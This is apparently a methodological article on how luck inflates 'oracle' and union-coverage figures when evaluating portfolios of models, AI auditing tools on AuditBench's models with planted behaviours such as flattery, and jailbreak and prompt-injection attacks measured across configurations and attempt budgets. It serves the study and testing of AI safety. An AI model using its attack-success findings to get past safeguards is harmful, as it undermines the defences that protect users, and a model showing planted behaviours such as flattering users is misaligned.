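Suppose five methods each have a 40% chance of success on every test case. If their runs are independent, at least one method succeeds on a given case with probability $1 - 0.6^5$, so together they cover about 92% of the cases, even if they are five copies of the same program. An evaluator who ran each copy once would see what looks like specialisation, because exactly one copy would succeed on about 26% of the cases. Each copy would have a marginal contribution of about 5 percentage points, due entirely to chance.

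The oracle score leaves this luck out, because the oracle picks the method with the best expected result on each case and earns only that expected result. If $p_{m,i}$ is the chance that method $m$ succeeds on case $i$ in one run, the oracle score and the expected union coverage from one independent run of each method are

$$O(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{m \in S} p_{m,i}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[U(S)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1-\prod_{m \in S}(1-p_{m,i})\Big).$$

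The five copies have an oracle score of 40%, the same as any one of them. The oracle score and union coverage are equal if every method always gets the same result on the same case. Otherwise union coverage is usually higher and never lower. Researchers often calculate an "oracle" from a single run of each method, but that figure is union coverage.

Someone who can run all five copies and recognise a correct answer can still reach 92%. They could also reach it by running one copy five times, so the result is no reason to build or buy the other four.

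A single run per case can't show whether a method that scores 40% has a 40% chance of success on every case or always succeeds on the same 40% of cases. If it always succeeds on the same cases, running it five times would still cover only 40%. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) compared ways of presenting web pages to AI agents and found that the tasks on which they gave different results were the ones whose results flipped when the same agent tried again.

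### Lucky solvers

Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown pointed out this bias in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2016), when solver researchers had been reporting oracle figures for over a decade. They also used identical copies as an example. If a randomised solver's running time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 700 seconds, the fastest of 20 copies takes 35 seconds on average, so the portfolio looks 20 times as fast as the one solver it contains.

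To measure the bias, they ran 21 randomised solvers 50 times each on 50 randomly generated SAT problems. Each run had a limit of 5,000 seconds, and a run that failed to finish counted as 50,000. The single best solver averaged 21,350 seconds. The usual calculation, which runs each solver once on each problem and takes the fastest time, gave an average of 5,961 seconds. Picking the solver with the best average on each problem gave 8,367 seconds. Luck therefore accounted for 2,406 of the 15,389 seconds apparently saved, or about 15% by their estimate.

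So most of the saving was real, at least on these problems. The corrected figure may still be slightly optimistic, because the same 50 runs were used to pick and score each solver. This bias grew with the number of randomised solvers and shrank when more runs were averaged. It could have had little effect on problems from real applications, where randomised solvers made up only 4% of the oracle's choices, compared with 81% on random problems.

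### Lucky language models

Language models are almost always randomised, so the bias should matter more for them. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares routers, programs that choose a model for each question, on a pool of 33 models. Its oracle counts a question as solved if any model's one recorded answer was correct, and this oracle beats the best routers by about 20 points. *LLMRouterBench* treats this kind of gap as confirmation of strong complementarity.

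Chen (2026), in *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, tested how much of such a gap would remain over repeated runs. Eleven open models answered each question 30 times on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Luck accounted for 12% to 36% of the gap between the best single model's accuracy and the union coverage.

Luck made up 43% of the gap on MATH-500 questions that at most three models got right in a single run, compared with 14% on the others. Marginal contribution is especially vulnerable to luck because it depends entirely on cases that only one method solved.

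Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, examined how quickly the bias shrinks. If $L$ equally good methods each get $G$ runs per case, picking the one with the highest observed average overstates its true performance by roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{G}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single run. Four times as many runs halve the bias. In their simulations the decline could be slower or faster when models' results were correlated, and it took about 50 runs to settle into a regular pattern.

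The study had only ten runs from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, so it had to extrapolate. On average, the best single model scored 82.4% and the corrected oracle 88.8%. Choosing models and scoring them on the same ten runs gave 89.4%, fairly close to the corrected figure, but the error on BigCodeBench was 4.5 points. Running every model once and having a perfect judge pick out any correct answer would give 91.7%.

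The subtitle of the paper says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. This figure compares ten runs of all 21 models, again with a perfect judge, with one run of the best model, at about 55 times the cost. It combines the benefit of having different models with the benefit of trying 210 times. (Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that builds model routers.)

*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026), a follow-up with stronger models, ran three of them 30 times on each of the 500 MATH-500 problems. A benchmark that recorded only one of the 30 runs would have reported an "oracle" score anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on the run. That 1.2-point range is about as wide as the oracle's real advantage over the best single model, estimated at 1.3 points (97.4% versus 96.1%).

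| Study and benchmark | Best single model | Oracle score | One run of every model | Luck's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, 11 models, GSM8K | 96.0% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 12% |
| Chen, 11 models, MATH-500 | 77.3% | 83.7% | 87.3% | 36% |
| Chen, 11 models, GPQA-Diamond | 50.6% | 87.8% | 93.4% | 13% |
| Fowler and colleagues, 21 models, 16 benchmarks | 82.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 31% |
| Chen, three newer models, MATH-500 | 96.1% | 97.4% | 98.0% | 32% |

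Some of the large apparent complementarity on GPQA-Diamond may be luck that repeated runs can't expose. Each question has four options, so if 11 models guessed blindly and each stuck to its guess in every run, their oracle score would be about 96%. A model that always answers C is reliably right on some questions without knowing any science. Similarly, an auditing agent that included flattery among its ten guesses for every target would reliably succeed on the models that flatter users. Only tests on new cases, or on targets with nothing to find, would show that such methods lack skill.

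### The repeat-run baseline

The simplest check is to compare a portfolio of $k$ methods, each run once, with one method run $k$ times. The union coverage of those $k$ runs is the repeat-run baseline. If a method succeeded in $c$ of $K$ recorded runs on a case, the chance that $k$ of those runs, drawn at random, include at least one success is

$$1-\binom{K-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{K}{k}.$$

If 8 of 16 runs on a case succeed, for example, two of those runs picked at random will include at least one success 77% of the time. Averaging this probability over all the cases gives the baseline without new experiments.

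The evaluator should calculate the share of cases each method solves at least once over repeated runs, and use the highest result. The method with the best mean score may not give that result, because it may gain little from repetition. For example, a method that always solves the same half of the cases stays at 50% however often it runs, while a method with a 40% chance of solving each case on each independent run is expected to reach about 92% in five runs.

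If one method were at least as good as the others on every case, running it $k$ times would cover at least as many cases, on average, as running each of the $k$ methods once. So if a portfolio beats the highest baseline by more than chance, no single method is best on every case. But a portfolio can also fall short of that baseline when no single method is best on every case. Suppose method A has a 50% chance on every case, and method B has a 90% chance on a fifth of the cases and no chance on the rest. One run of each covers 59% of cases on average, and two runs of A cover 75%, even though B is much better than A on the cases it can solve.

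In Chen's follow-up, three runs of Nemotron Nano together solved about 98% of the problems, practically the same share as one run of each of the three models. With only three runs available, using the other two models would add almost nothing. But Nano failed all 30 runs on two problems that another model sometimes solved, so there was still some real difference between the models.

*Oracle, will I ever learn?* applied the same idea to programs that predict missing facts, using 20 separately trained copies of each program. Mixed groups of about 20 copies performed as well as 20 copies of the best program. Mixing therefore removed the need to find out which program was best, but it didn't clearly outperform using 20 copies of that program.

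### Shuffling the outcomes

A shuffling test estimates how large a lead the oracle would have over the single best method by luck alone. For each case, the evaluator randomly reassigns the outcomes among the methods. This keeps the number of successes on each case the same, so hard cases remain hard, but it removes any link between a method and the cases it does best on. The evaluator then recalculates the oracle's lead, and repeats the shuffle and recalculation a few thousand times. If the real lead is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, luck is an unlikely explanation.

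Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) developed this test in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, using models that should hardly differ. They trained the same model five times on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed, and had each version answer each of 240 new problems 16 times. They counted a problem as covered if at least 10% of a version's 16 answers (so at least two) were correct. An oracle choosing the best version for each problem covered 11.3 points more than the best single version. Shuffling produced an average gap of 9.6 points, and about 7% of shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one.

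The plain shuffle assumes that all the methods are equally good, which is rarely true of auditing tools. When it redistributes a strong method's successes to weak ones, it can create a large artificial gap that hides real specialisation. Cakiroglu and colleagues saw this when they combined their five models with five smaller ones. The observed gap was 15.0 points and the plain shuffle averaged 14.8, which suggests pure luck. But when they used a second shuffle that also kept each method's total successes fixed, it averaged 10.3 points, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand matched the observed gap.

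The second version is the better default for comparing methods of unequal quality, but it assumes that a better method improves the odds of success by the same factor on every case. In simulations where the advantage was instead a constant number of percentage points, the test gave a false alarm in up to a third of trials at one of the three thresholds tested.

### Split runs and statistical power

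A significant shuffling test doesn't measure how large the true gap is. Subtracting the shuffled average from the observed gap doesn't measure it well either, because in simulations with true gaps of at least two points, this recovered only 14–35% of the true gap.

To estimate how much the methods complement each other, the evaluator can divide each method's runs in half, choose the best method for each case on the first half, and score it on the second. Luck in the first half won't carry over to the second. The evaluator also has to choose the single best method on the first half, or the comparison will favour that method. For the five geometry models, this reduced the oracle's lead from 11.3 points to 2.0. The estimate may be somewhat low, because the evaluator will choose the wrong method more often with only half the runs.

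A cruder version is possible with only two runs per case. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) scored every question on two runs and treated one model's lead over another as noise if it reversed in the second run.

A test that finds no significant complementarity may simply have too little data, so its result means very little without an estimate of how often it would detect a real difference. Cakiroglu and colleagues estimated this by simulating models with real but scattered differences. When the true gap was about five points, their tests detected it only half the time with 16 answers per problem, and 90% of the time with 64. When the gap was about two points, even 64 answers were rarely enough. Before collecting data, an evaluator can simulate the smallest advantage that would matter and count how often the planned test detects it.

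### Why the estimates differ

These studies seem to disagree about how much complementarity remains after removing luck. Chen attributes 64–88% of the gain to real differences, while Cakiroglu and colleagues couldn't clearly establish any in their main experiment. The choice of models probably explains most of the disagreement. Chen's 11 models came from several developers, while the five geometry models differed only in their random seeds. When Cakiroglu and colleagues trained two models longer and on different datasets, the gap was 5.4 points, compared with an average of about 3 when shuffled, and none of the 2,000 shuffles matched it.

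The studies also differ in their analysis. Chen chose and scored the best model on the same 30 runs, which makes the real part look somewhat larger than it is. Fowler and colleagues relied on extrapolation. Cakiroglu and colleagues used separate runs for choosing and scoring in their split-run estimate, but their tests could easily have missed a small advantage.

Even on the same 500 maths problems, the oracle's estimated lead was 6.4 points for Chen's 11 small models and 1.3 for the three newer ones. An evaluator of auditing tools therefore can't take a typical percentage from these studies and subtract it. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that even a real lead would not show that anyone could pick the right method in advance.

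### Applying the tests to AuditBench

AuditBench has 16 runs for each configuration on each target, which is enough for all of these tests. With that many runs, raw union coverage is almost meaningless, since a target counts as covered if any of its 208 investigations succeeded. Choosing the configuration with the most successes on each target is better, but still biased upward. If all 13 configurations had a 50% chance of success on some target, the luckiest would succeed in about 71% of its runs on average.

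The agent with sparse autoencoders seemed to be a specialist on the model biased against AI regulation, succeeding in 8 of 16 runs against the default agent's 1 of 16. Fisher's exact test, a shuffling test for a single case, gives this difference a p-value of 0.015. This means that if the nine successes were divided at random between two groups of 16 runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time. That would be decent evidence if this were the only comparison, but 12 tools and 56 targets give 672 comparisons with the default agent, so up to about ten differences this unlikely could arise even if no tool had any effect. The true number would probably be lower, because such differences are less likely on targets that nearly all runs or almost no runs solve.

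The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A tool would then need 13 successes in 16 runs to count as different from a default agent with one success. Activation oracles and two of the scaffolded tools meet this standard on this target, but sparse autoencoders don't. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it is designed only to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 5%, but the sparse autoencoder result would pass only if at least 209 of the 672 comparisons did. Cakiroglu and colleagues used this procedure on 156 of their tests, and four remained significant.

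Strict correction can miss real improvements. A tool that really raised the success rate to 50% on this target would reach 13 successes only about 1% of the time. Combining the four targets that share a behaviour gives much more statistical power, with 64 runs per tool and only 168 comparisons. At this level, the large differences that Petri's transcripts made on Defer-To-Users and Animal Welfare easily pass the Bonferroni threshold, so they are very unlikely to be due to luck.

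For the table as a whole, an evaluator should use the shuffle that keeps each tool's total fixed within each of the four training groups. Otherwise the test will probably only show again that scaffolded text completion works best on document-trained models. The evaluator can then choose a configuration for each target on eight runs and score it on the other eight. This gives a fair estimate of the oracle score for these 56 models, but not for new ones. A stricter test would choose the configuration for each behaviour using three of its four targets and score it on the fourth, to check that the tool is good at finding the behaviour and doesn't depend on a quirk of one trained model.

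## Best, average and combined success rates in robustness tests

In a robustness test, evaluators attack a model to find out how often its safeguards fail. The defender is exposed on a test case if any attempt succeeds, and a lucky success does as much damage as a reliable one. So union coverage may be the right measure of a defender's exposure, even though it can make a set of auditing tools look better than it is. An attacker can also usually see which attempt worked, while an auditor often can't.

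An attack usually has adjustable settings, and each combination of settings is a configuration. The results table lists configurations instead of methods, and each test case is one image or one harmful request.

### Worst-case scoring for image classifiers

The argument for scoring each case by its worst result comes from research on image classifiers, where an attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels a slightly altered image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, criticised two common ways of reporting such tests. Some papers listed the error rate under each attack configuration, which made a defence look strong if it withstood most of them. Others reported the highest of these error rates, which can still be much too low. Suppose there are 100 images and 100 configurations, and each configuration fools the classifier on only one image, a different one each time. The highest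 error rate is 1%, but the combined rate is 100% because every image is mislabelled under some configuration.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, puts the rule as a formula. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the classifier still labels image $x$ correctly under configuration $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. The guide recommends reporting

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a}\; f(a(x)) \quad\text{rather than}\quad \min_{a}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; f(a(x)).$$

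The recommended score takes the worst result on each image and then averages over the images, so it equals one minus the union coverage of the configurations. The other score averages over the images for each configuration and then takes the worst average. The guide argues that scoring case by case also makes defences easier to compare. If one defence holds up better against some configurations and a second against others, a list of separate rates doesn't show which is stronger.

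The guide also uses case-by-case results to find mistakes. A configuration with full access to the model should succeed on almost every case where a configuration limited to inputs and outputs does. If the limited configuration succeeds on many cases where the full-access one fails, the evaluator has probably set up the full-access one badly. In a comparison of auditing tools, readers could easily mistake the same pattern for evidence that the tools complement each other.

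*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) turned the rule into a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attack configurations with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 classifiers from published papers on defences. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

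Most of that drop came from using better configurations, since one of the four alone beat the reported figure for 45 of the 49 classifiers. Combining them added little. In 41 of the 46 results in the paper's main table, the combined accuracy was less than one point below the strongest single configuration's on the same classifier (59.53% against 59.54%, for example), and the largest gap was 2.2 points. But the strongest configuration varied by classifier. Even the most reliable of the four fell almost 12 points short of the best on one classifier, and the least reliable fell 89 points short, so running all four mainly protected evaluators from relying on the wrong one.

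These classifiers give the same answer every time they see the same image, so a successful attack stays successful. For a few defences that behave randomly, Croce and Hein instead ran the test five times and, for each image, took the configuration with the best average result. This is close to an oracle score, but luck has little effect on it because the results are averaged.

Later benchmarks have reported average and worst-case results separately. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) scored 16 defences both ways against many kinds of attack, and called robustness to the worst case a significant open problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten image classifiers under several limits on how much an image could change, whereas evaluators often use only one. Accuracy under attack fell by 23.5 points under the worst-case measure, but by only about half as much (12.3 points) when averaged over the limits.

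### Reporting a whole family of configurations

Papers on attacks against language models often report one configuration, and later papers then treat its score as the strength of the whole attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose publishing the success rate of every configuration tested, along with four summary figures. These are the best rate, the mean rate, union coverage, and a new measure called variant sensitivity:

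$$V = \frac{\text{best rate} - \text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}}.$$

Variant sensitivity, $V$, is 0 if every configuration does equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. The best success rate is $1/(1-V)$ times the mean, so when $V$ is 0.8, the best configuration's success rate is five times the average.

The experiment used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, three small open models and two attacks, one with nine configurations and the other with 36.

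| Target model | Configurations | Best rate | Mean rate | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Llama resisted every configuration of the attack on only 57 of the 100 requests, but someone who saw only the best rate would think it had resisted on 83.

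Variant sensitivity depends heavily on which configurations researchers include. On Llama, 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded. Leaving them out raises the mean from 2.7% to 8.1% and lowers variant sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.52, while the best rate and union coverage stay the same. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to state how they weight the configurations, but values from two papers with different grids of settings still couldn't be compared. Adding configurations can raise union coverage but never lower it, so the 100% from 36 configurations and the 88% from nine don't show which attack is the greater threat to Mistral.

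### Whether the best rate is enough

The best rate describes only one configuration, and other configurations may succeed where that one fails. Maple and colleagues make this point in reply to what they call the strongest counterargument, that the best rate is the right figure to report because it shows what an attacker can actually do. They don't want to abandon the best rate. Their reply seems right, and the counterargument also supports union coverage, since an attacker who can run the best configuration can usually run the next one as well.

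The objection is stronger against the mean rate and variant sensitivity, because an attacker who knows the best configuration has no reason to pick one at random. Maple and colleagues argue that these figures still help researchers compare attacks. For example, an attack with a best rate of 80% and a variant sensitivity of 0.8 has a mean rate of 16%, while one with a best rate of 50% and a variant sensitivity of 0.2 has a mean rate of 40%. The second would be the better choice for someone who couldn't tune the settings to a new target, though that is a fairly narrow use.

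They also answer two practical objections. The first is cost, and they respond by asking researchers to report only the configurations they ran anyway. The second is that readers can already work all this out from published papers. They reply that papers that give several success rates rarely show which requests each configuration succeeded on, and nobody can calculate union coverage without that information.

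Union coverage can still overstate the danger from a particular attacker. Goodfellow notes that a service may ban an account that seems to be trying many attacks, and that some attackers don't have time to try many. Union coverage can also understate the danger from a patient attacker, who may try configurations that the evaluator never tested.

### Exposure and complementarity

Maple and colleagues go further and say that union coverage well above the best rate indicates that the configurations are complementary. Their data don't support this. Their nine-configuration attack came in three versions, each run at three depths. At the shallowest depth on Mistral, the versions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. If those were each version's chances on every request, with successes independent of one another, the expected union coverage would be

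$$1-(0.81\times0.83\times0.76) = 48.9\%.$$

The observed figure was 48%. The same calculation for every depth and both models gives this:

| Model and depth | Success rates of the three versions | Expected from luck alone | Observed union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 1 | 19%, 17%, 24% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B, 2 | 42%, 31%, 47% | 78.8% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B, 3 | 53%, 55%, 69% | 93.4% | 88% |
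| Qwen3-0.6B, 1 | 28%, 31%, 35% | 67.7% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2 | 53%, 56%, 61% | 91.9% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 | 61%, 64%, 75% | 96.5% | 93% |

In all six comparisons, coverage would have been at least as high if the versions had succeeded independently of one another. With 100 requests, differences of a point or two are not meaningful, but the larger shortfalls are what one would expect if some requests are harder than others for every version. The shortfall is much larger in the paper's most striking result, on Llama, where independent successes at the 36 published rates would give about 64% coverage, against the 43% observed.

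The configurations may still have different strengths. Differences in difficulty between requests lower union coverage and specialisation raises it, so the two effects could partly cancel out. Union coverage can't separate them, because it stays the same when successes on the same request are swapped between configurations.

The comparison lacks a baseline in which a single configuration is run three times. At the shallowest depth on Mistral, three runs of the configuration with a 24% success rate would cover 24% of requests if it always succeeded on the same ones, and about 56% if it had the same chance on all of them. The observed combined rate of 48% falls between these, so only the repeat runs could show whether using three versions helped.

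The 48% is bad news for a defender even if luck decided many of the successes, but luck matters when deciding what to fix. Maple and colleagues suggest using union coverage to prioritise patches. If many of the successes were lucky, a second round of testing would find a somewhat different 48 requests, and patching only the first 48 would leave the others open.

### What repetition can do

Chouldechova and colleagues ran this kind of control on an earlier claim that trying many different sampling settings, such as temperature, makes attacks more effective. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate of a single attempt was about 20% under nearly all the settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts was much higher under more random settings, even though all 49 attempts used the same setting. More randomness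 lowered the chance of success on many requests and raised it slightly above zero on others, so the average stayed about the same while more requests succeeded at least once.

The claim had also rested on an unequal comparison. The new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method in effect had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one to succeed, while the older one had a single attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

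Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its outputs very random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, with about 50 attempts each, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, and some of the 160 requests weren't really harmful, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But the earlier study's baseline was a single attempt at each unmodified request, which made every method look better than it should have.

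### Success rates at several budgets

Some published results now state the number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates for attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads. Against GPT 5.6 Sol, 3.1% of single attempts succeeded, and attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Against Claude Opus 5, they succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If attacks on Sol had been equally likely to succeed in every case, the success rate within 15 independent attempts would have been about 38%.

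Results for an older model cover a wider range. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If all the cases had been equally hard, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation by assuming that the chance of success per attempt follows a beta distribution across requests. For a large number of attempts $N$, the share of requests that still resist is then roughly

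$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the distribution and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the resisting share by the same factor, $10^{-\alpha}$. For Opus 4.5, that share fell from 66.4% to 37% between ten and 100 attempts. If the pattern continued, it would fall to about 21% by 1,000, though two points are a thin basis for a forecast. With results from 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

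Rankings can also change with the budget. In one of their tests, one configuration did worse than another with a single attempt but better with 15. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger reversal on 50 requests. Under the original budgets, one attack had a success rate of 64% and another had 32%. When each could produce at most five responses per request, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the response limit may not explain all of the reversal. A curve of success rate against number of attempts would show both kinds of change.

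### Judge errors add up

When one successful attempt is enough to count a request as a success, one mistake by the judge is also enough. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, it will record at least one false success on 30% of the requests that a model always resists after 36 attempts, and on 63% after 100.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. A check that looked only for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A stricter judge, a language model following written scoring rules, found successes for 50% of requests, up from 0% with a single attempt. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Repetition probably exposed real failures, but the refusal-phrase check gave twice the success rate of the stricter judge.

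The Llama results of Maple and colleagues are somewhat reassuring on this point. Their judge recorded no successes in the 2,400 responses from the 24 configurations that never worked, so it can't have been accepting 1% of failures everywhere. It may still have made more mistakes on the other 12 configurations, whose responses were different enough that it judged some successful. An evaluator can check this with fairly little work by having people read the responses judged successful on requests with only one recorded success, because a single wrong judgement there is enough to raise union coverage.

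## Turning complementary methods into a combination that works

An investigator who ran all 13 AuditBench configurations once on the same model would have 130 guesses about what was wrong with it. The benchmark's judge can pick out a correct guess because it is given the planted behaviour. An investigator wouldn't have that information, so high union coverage is useful only with some other way to tell correct guesses from incorrect ones.

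An investigator can combine methods in four common ways: run them all and act on any alarm, take a vote among them, run them in sequence so that later methods check what earlier ones flagged, or look at each case and choose one method for it.

### The false alarms of a union

Suppose three detectors each catch 60% of bad cases and flag 5% of good ones, and their results are independent. Flagging a case when at least one detector flags it catches $1-0.4^3 = 93.6\%$ of the bad cases and flags $1-0.95^3 = 14.3\%$ of the good ones. If 100 cases out of 10,000 are bad, the combined detectors catch about 94 of them and raise 1,412 false alarms, while one detector alone catches 60 and raises 495. Each additional bad case caught therefore comes with about 27 more false alarms.

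Whether that is worth it depends on how long an alarm takes to check. At a minute each, the extra false alarms would take about two working days to check, which is very little if a missed case could do serious harm. If each alarm took a week to investigate, nobody could follow up 1,500 of them.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a union's false-alarm rate always lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of the rates, here 5% and 15%. Independent detectors are thus close to the worst case. In the study's test, the best single classifier caught 46 of 49 cases, the best pair caught 48, and adding a third did not increase the total. The classifiers kept the same thresholds throughout, so the pair's small gain may have come with more false alarms.

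### One detector with a looser threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the user sets the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Anyone who can tolerate 1,412 false alarms could lower the threshold of one detector until it produces that many. If the scores of good and bad cases follow two bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example would then catch about 80 bad cases instead of 60. In that case, the improvement from adding the other two detectors is only the rise from 80 to 94.

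The evaluator can also tighten the thresholds until the combination raises only as many false alarms as one detector did. In a union of three independent detectors, each can then flag only 1.7% of good cases. The last column of the table compares several rules this way, again assuming bell curves and independence.

| Rule | Bad cases caught | False alarms | Bad cases caught if thresholds are reset to give 495 false alarms |
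|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 60 | 495 | 60 |
| Any alarm | 94 | 1,412 | 80 |
| At least two alarms | 65 | 72 | 88 |
| All three alarms | 22 | 1 | 83 |

Assuming that the detectors make errors independently makes all of these combinations look better than they are. If the three detectors missed the same bad cases but raised false alarms on different good ones, acting on any alarm would still catch only 60 bad cases and would raise nearly 1,500 false alarms. A single detector with a looser threshold would do much better.

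Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, reports the share of faulty programs caught and the share of correct programs flagged for every union of readings. AI auditors read 110 short programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. Eight readings by the standard auditor caught 30.0% of the faulty programs and flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Twenty pooled readings from three families of auditor caught 48.2% but flagged 36.0%.

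Those figures count only findings that an auditor considered serious enough to block the program. Under that rule, eight readings by Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 4 of the 110 faulty programs. When Dong counted findings of any severity, the same readings caught 59.1% and flagged 34.0% of the correct programs. One model with the looser rule caught more than the pool of 20 readings under the strict rule, with slightly fewer false alarms. The looser rule was exploratory and the confidence intervals overlap, so this doesn't prove that the single model is better. But anyone who compared only catch rates under the strict rule would have dismissed Sonnet.

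A union also worked well in another of Dong's experiments. Half of 280 small data tables contained a planted fault, such as mixed units or duplicated rows. A conventional program that checked the tables against their documentation caught 92 of the 140 faulty ones and flagged no clean ones. The AI auditor caught 65 and flagged 4 clean ones. Together they caught 112, with the same 4 false alarms.

The methods succeeded on different tables because they work differently. The AI auditor noticed, for example, that three atoms with radii spanning 135 picometres couldn't have an average radius of 1.6, but it missed every table with duplicated rows. The tables came from only four datasets, so the gain could be quite different on other datasets.

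Measuring false alarms also requires cases that are actually free of defects. In a third experiment, the AI auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean reports, and 8 of those flags pointed to real, unintended defects.

### Voting

In the ten-case table, a majority vote among A, B and C would confirm only cases 1 to 5, one fewer than A finds on its own. Voting discards any finding that only one method makes, and those findings are the reason for adding a complementary method.

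Voting can work well when every method is fairly good at every case. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) calculated that a majority vote is almost perfect with 20 or more detectors that each miss less than 20% of malware. If each detector misses half or more, voting is useless regardless of the number of detectors. The default agent in AuditBench misses nearly two-thirds of the time.

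Shared mistakes weaken a vote further. If the errors of $K$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent votes, by the same reasoning as for test cases that come in groups. With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6, and no number of judges is worth more than five. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a value of 3.51 for ten AI judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found about 2.2 for nine. Choosing judges from different model families didn't remove the problem.

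So it isn't surprising that voting often gains little. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge, at three times the cost. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

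### Running methods in sequence

Two methods can be combined by running the second only on the cases the first flagged. In the example, the first detector flags 555 cases. A second, independent detector would confirm 36 of the 60 bad cases and only about 25 of the 495 false alarms. This takes 10,555 runs instead of the 20,000 needed to run both on everything, but the second detector cannot recover the 40 bad cases that the first missed. The first stage should therefore flag cases readily, perhaps by using a union of detectors that take little compute, and the second stage should be accurate.

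*Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) shows that a second stage that isn't accurate enough can remove correct alarms along with false ones. An ensemble of classifiers correctly flagged 192 malicious conversations, missed 23 and raised 27 false alarms. Five language models then each reviewed the alarms. Depending on the model, they withdrew 11–59% of the false alarms, but also 2–54% of the correct ones. Because they reviewed only the alarms, they couldn't recover the 23 missed conversations, although the same models flagged 48–78% of those when they classified every conversation.

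Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, gives a useful way to account for such gains and losses when a check picks one answer from several candidates:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{recoverable, check applies})\,q - P(\text{already right, check applies})\,h.$$

A case is recoverable if the default answer is wrong but another candidate is right. Among the cases it applies to, the check corrects a share $q$ of the recoverable ones and introduces an error in a share $h$ of those where the default answer was right.

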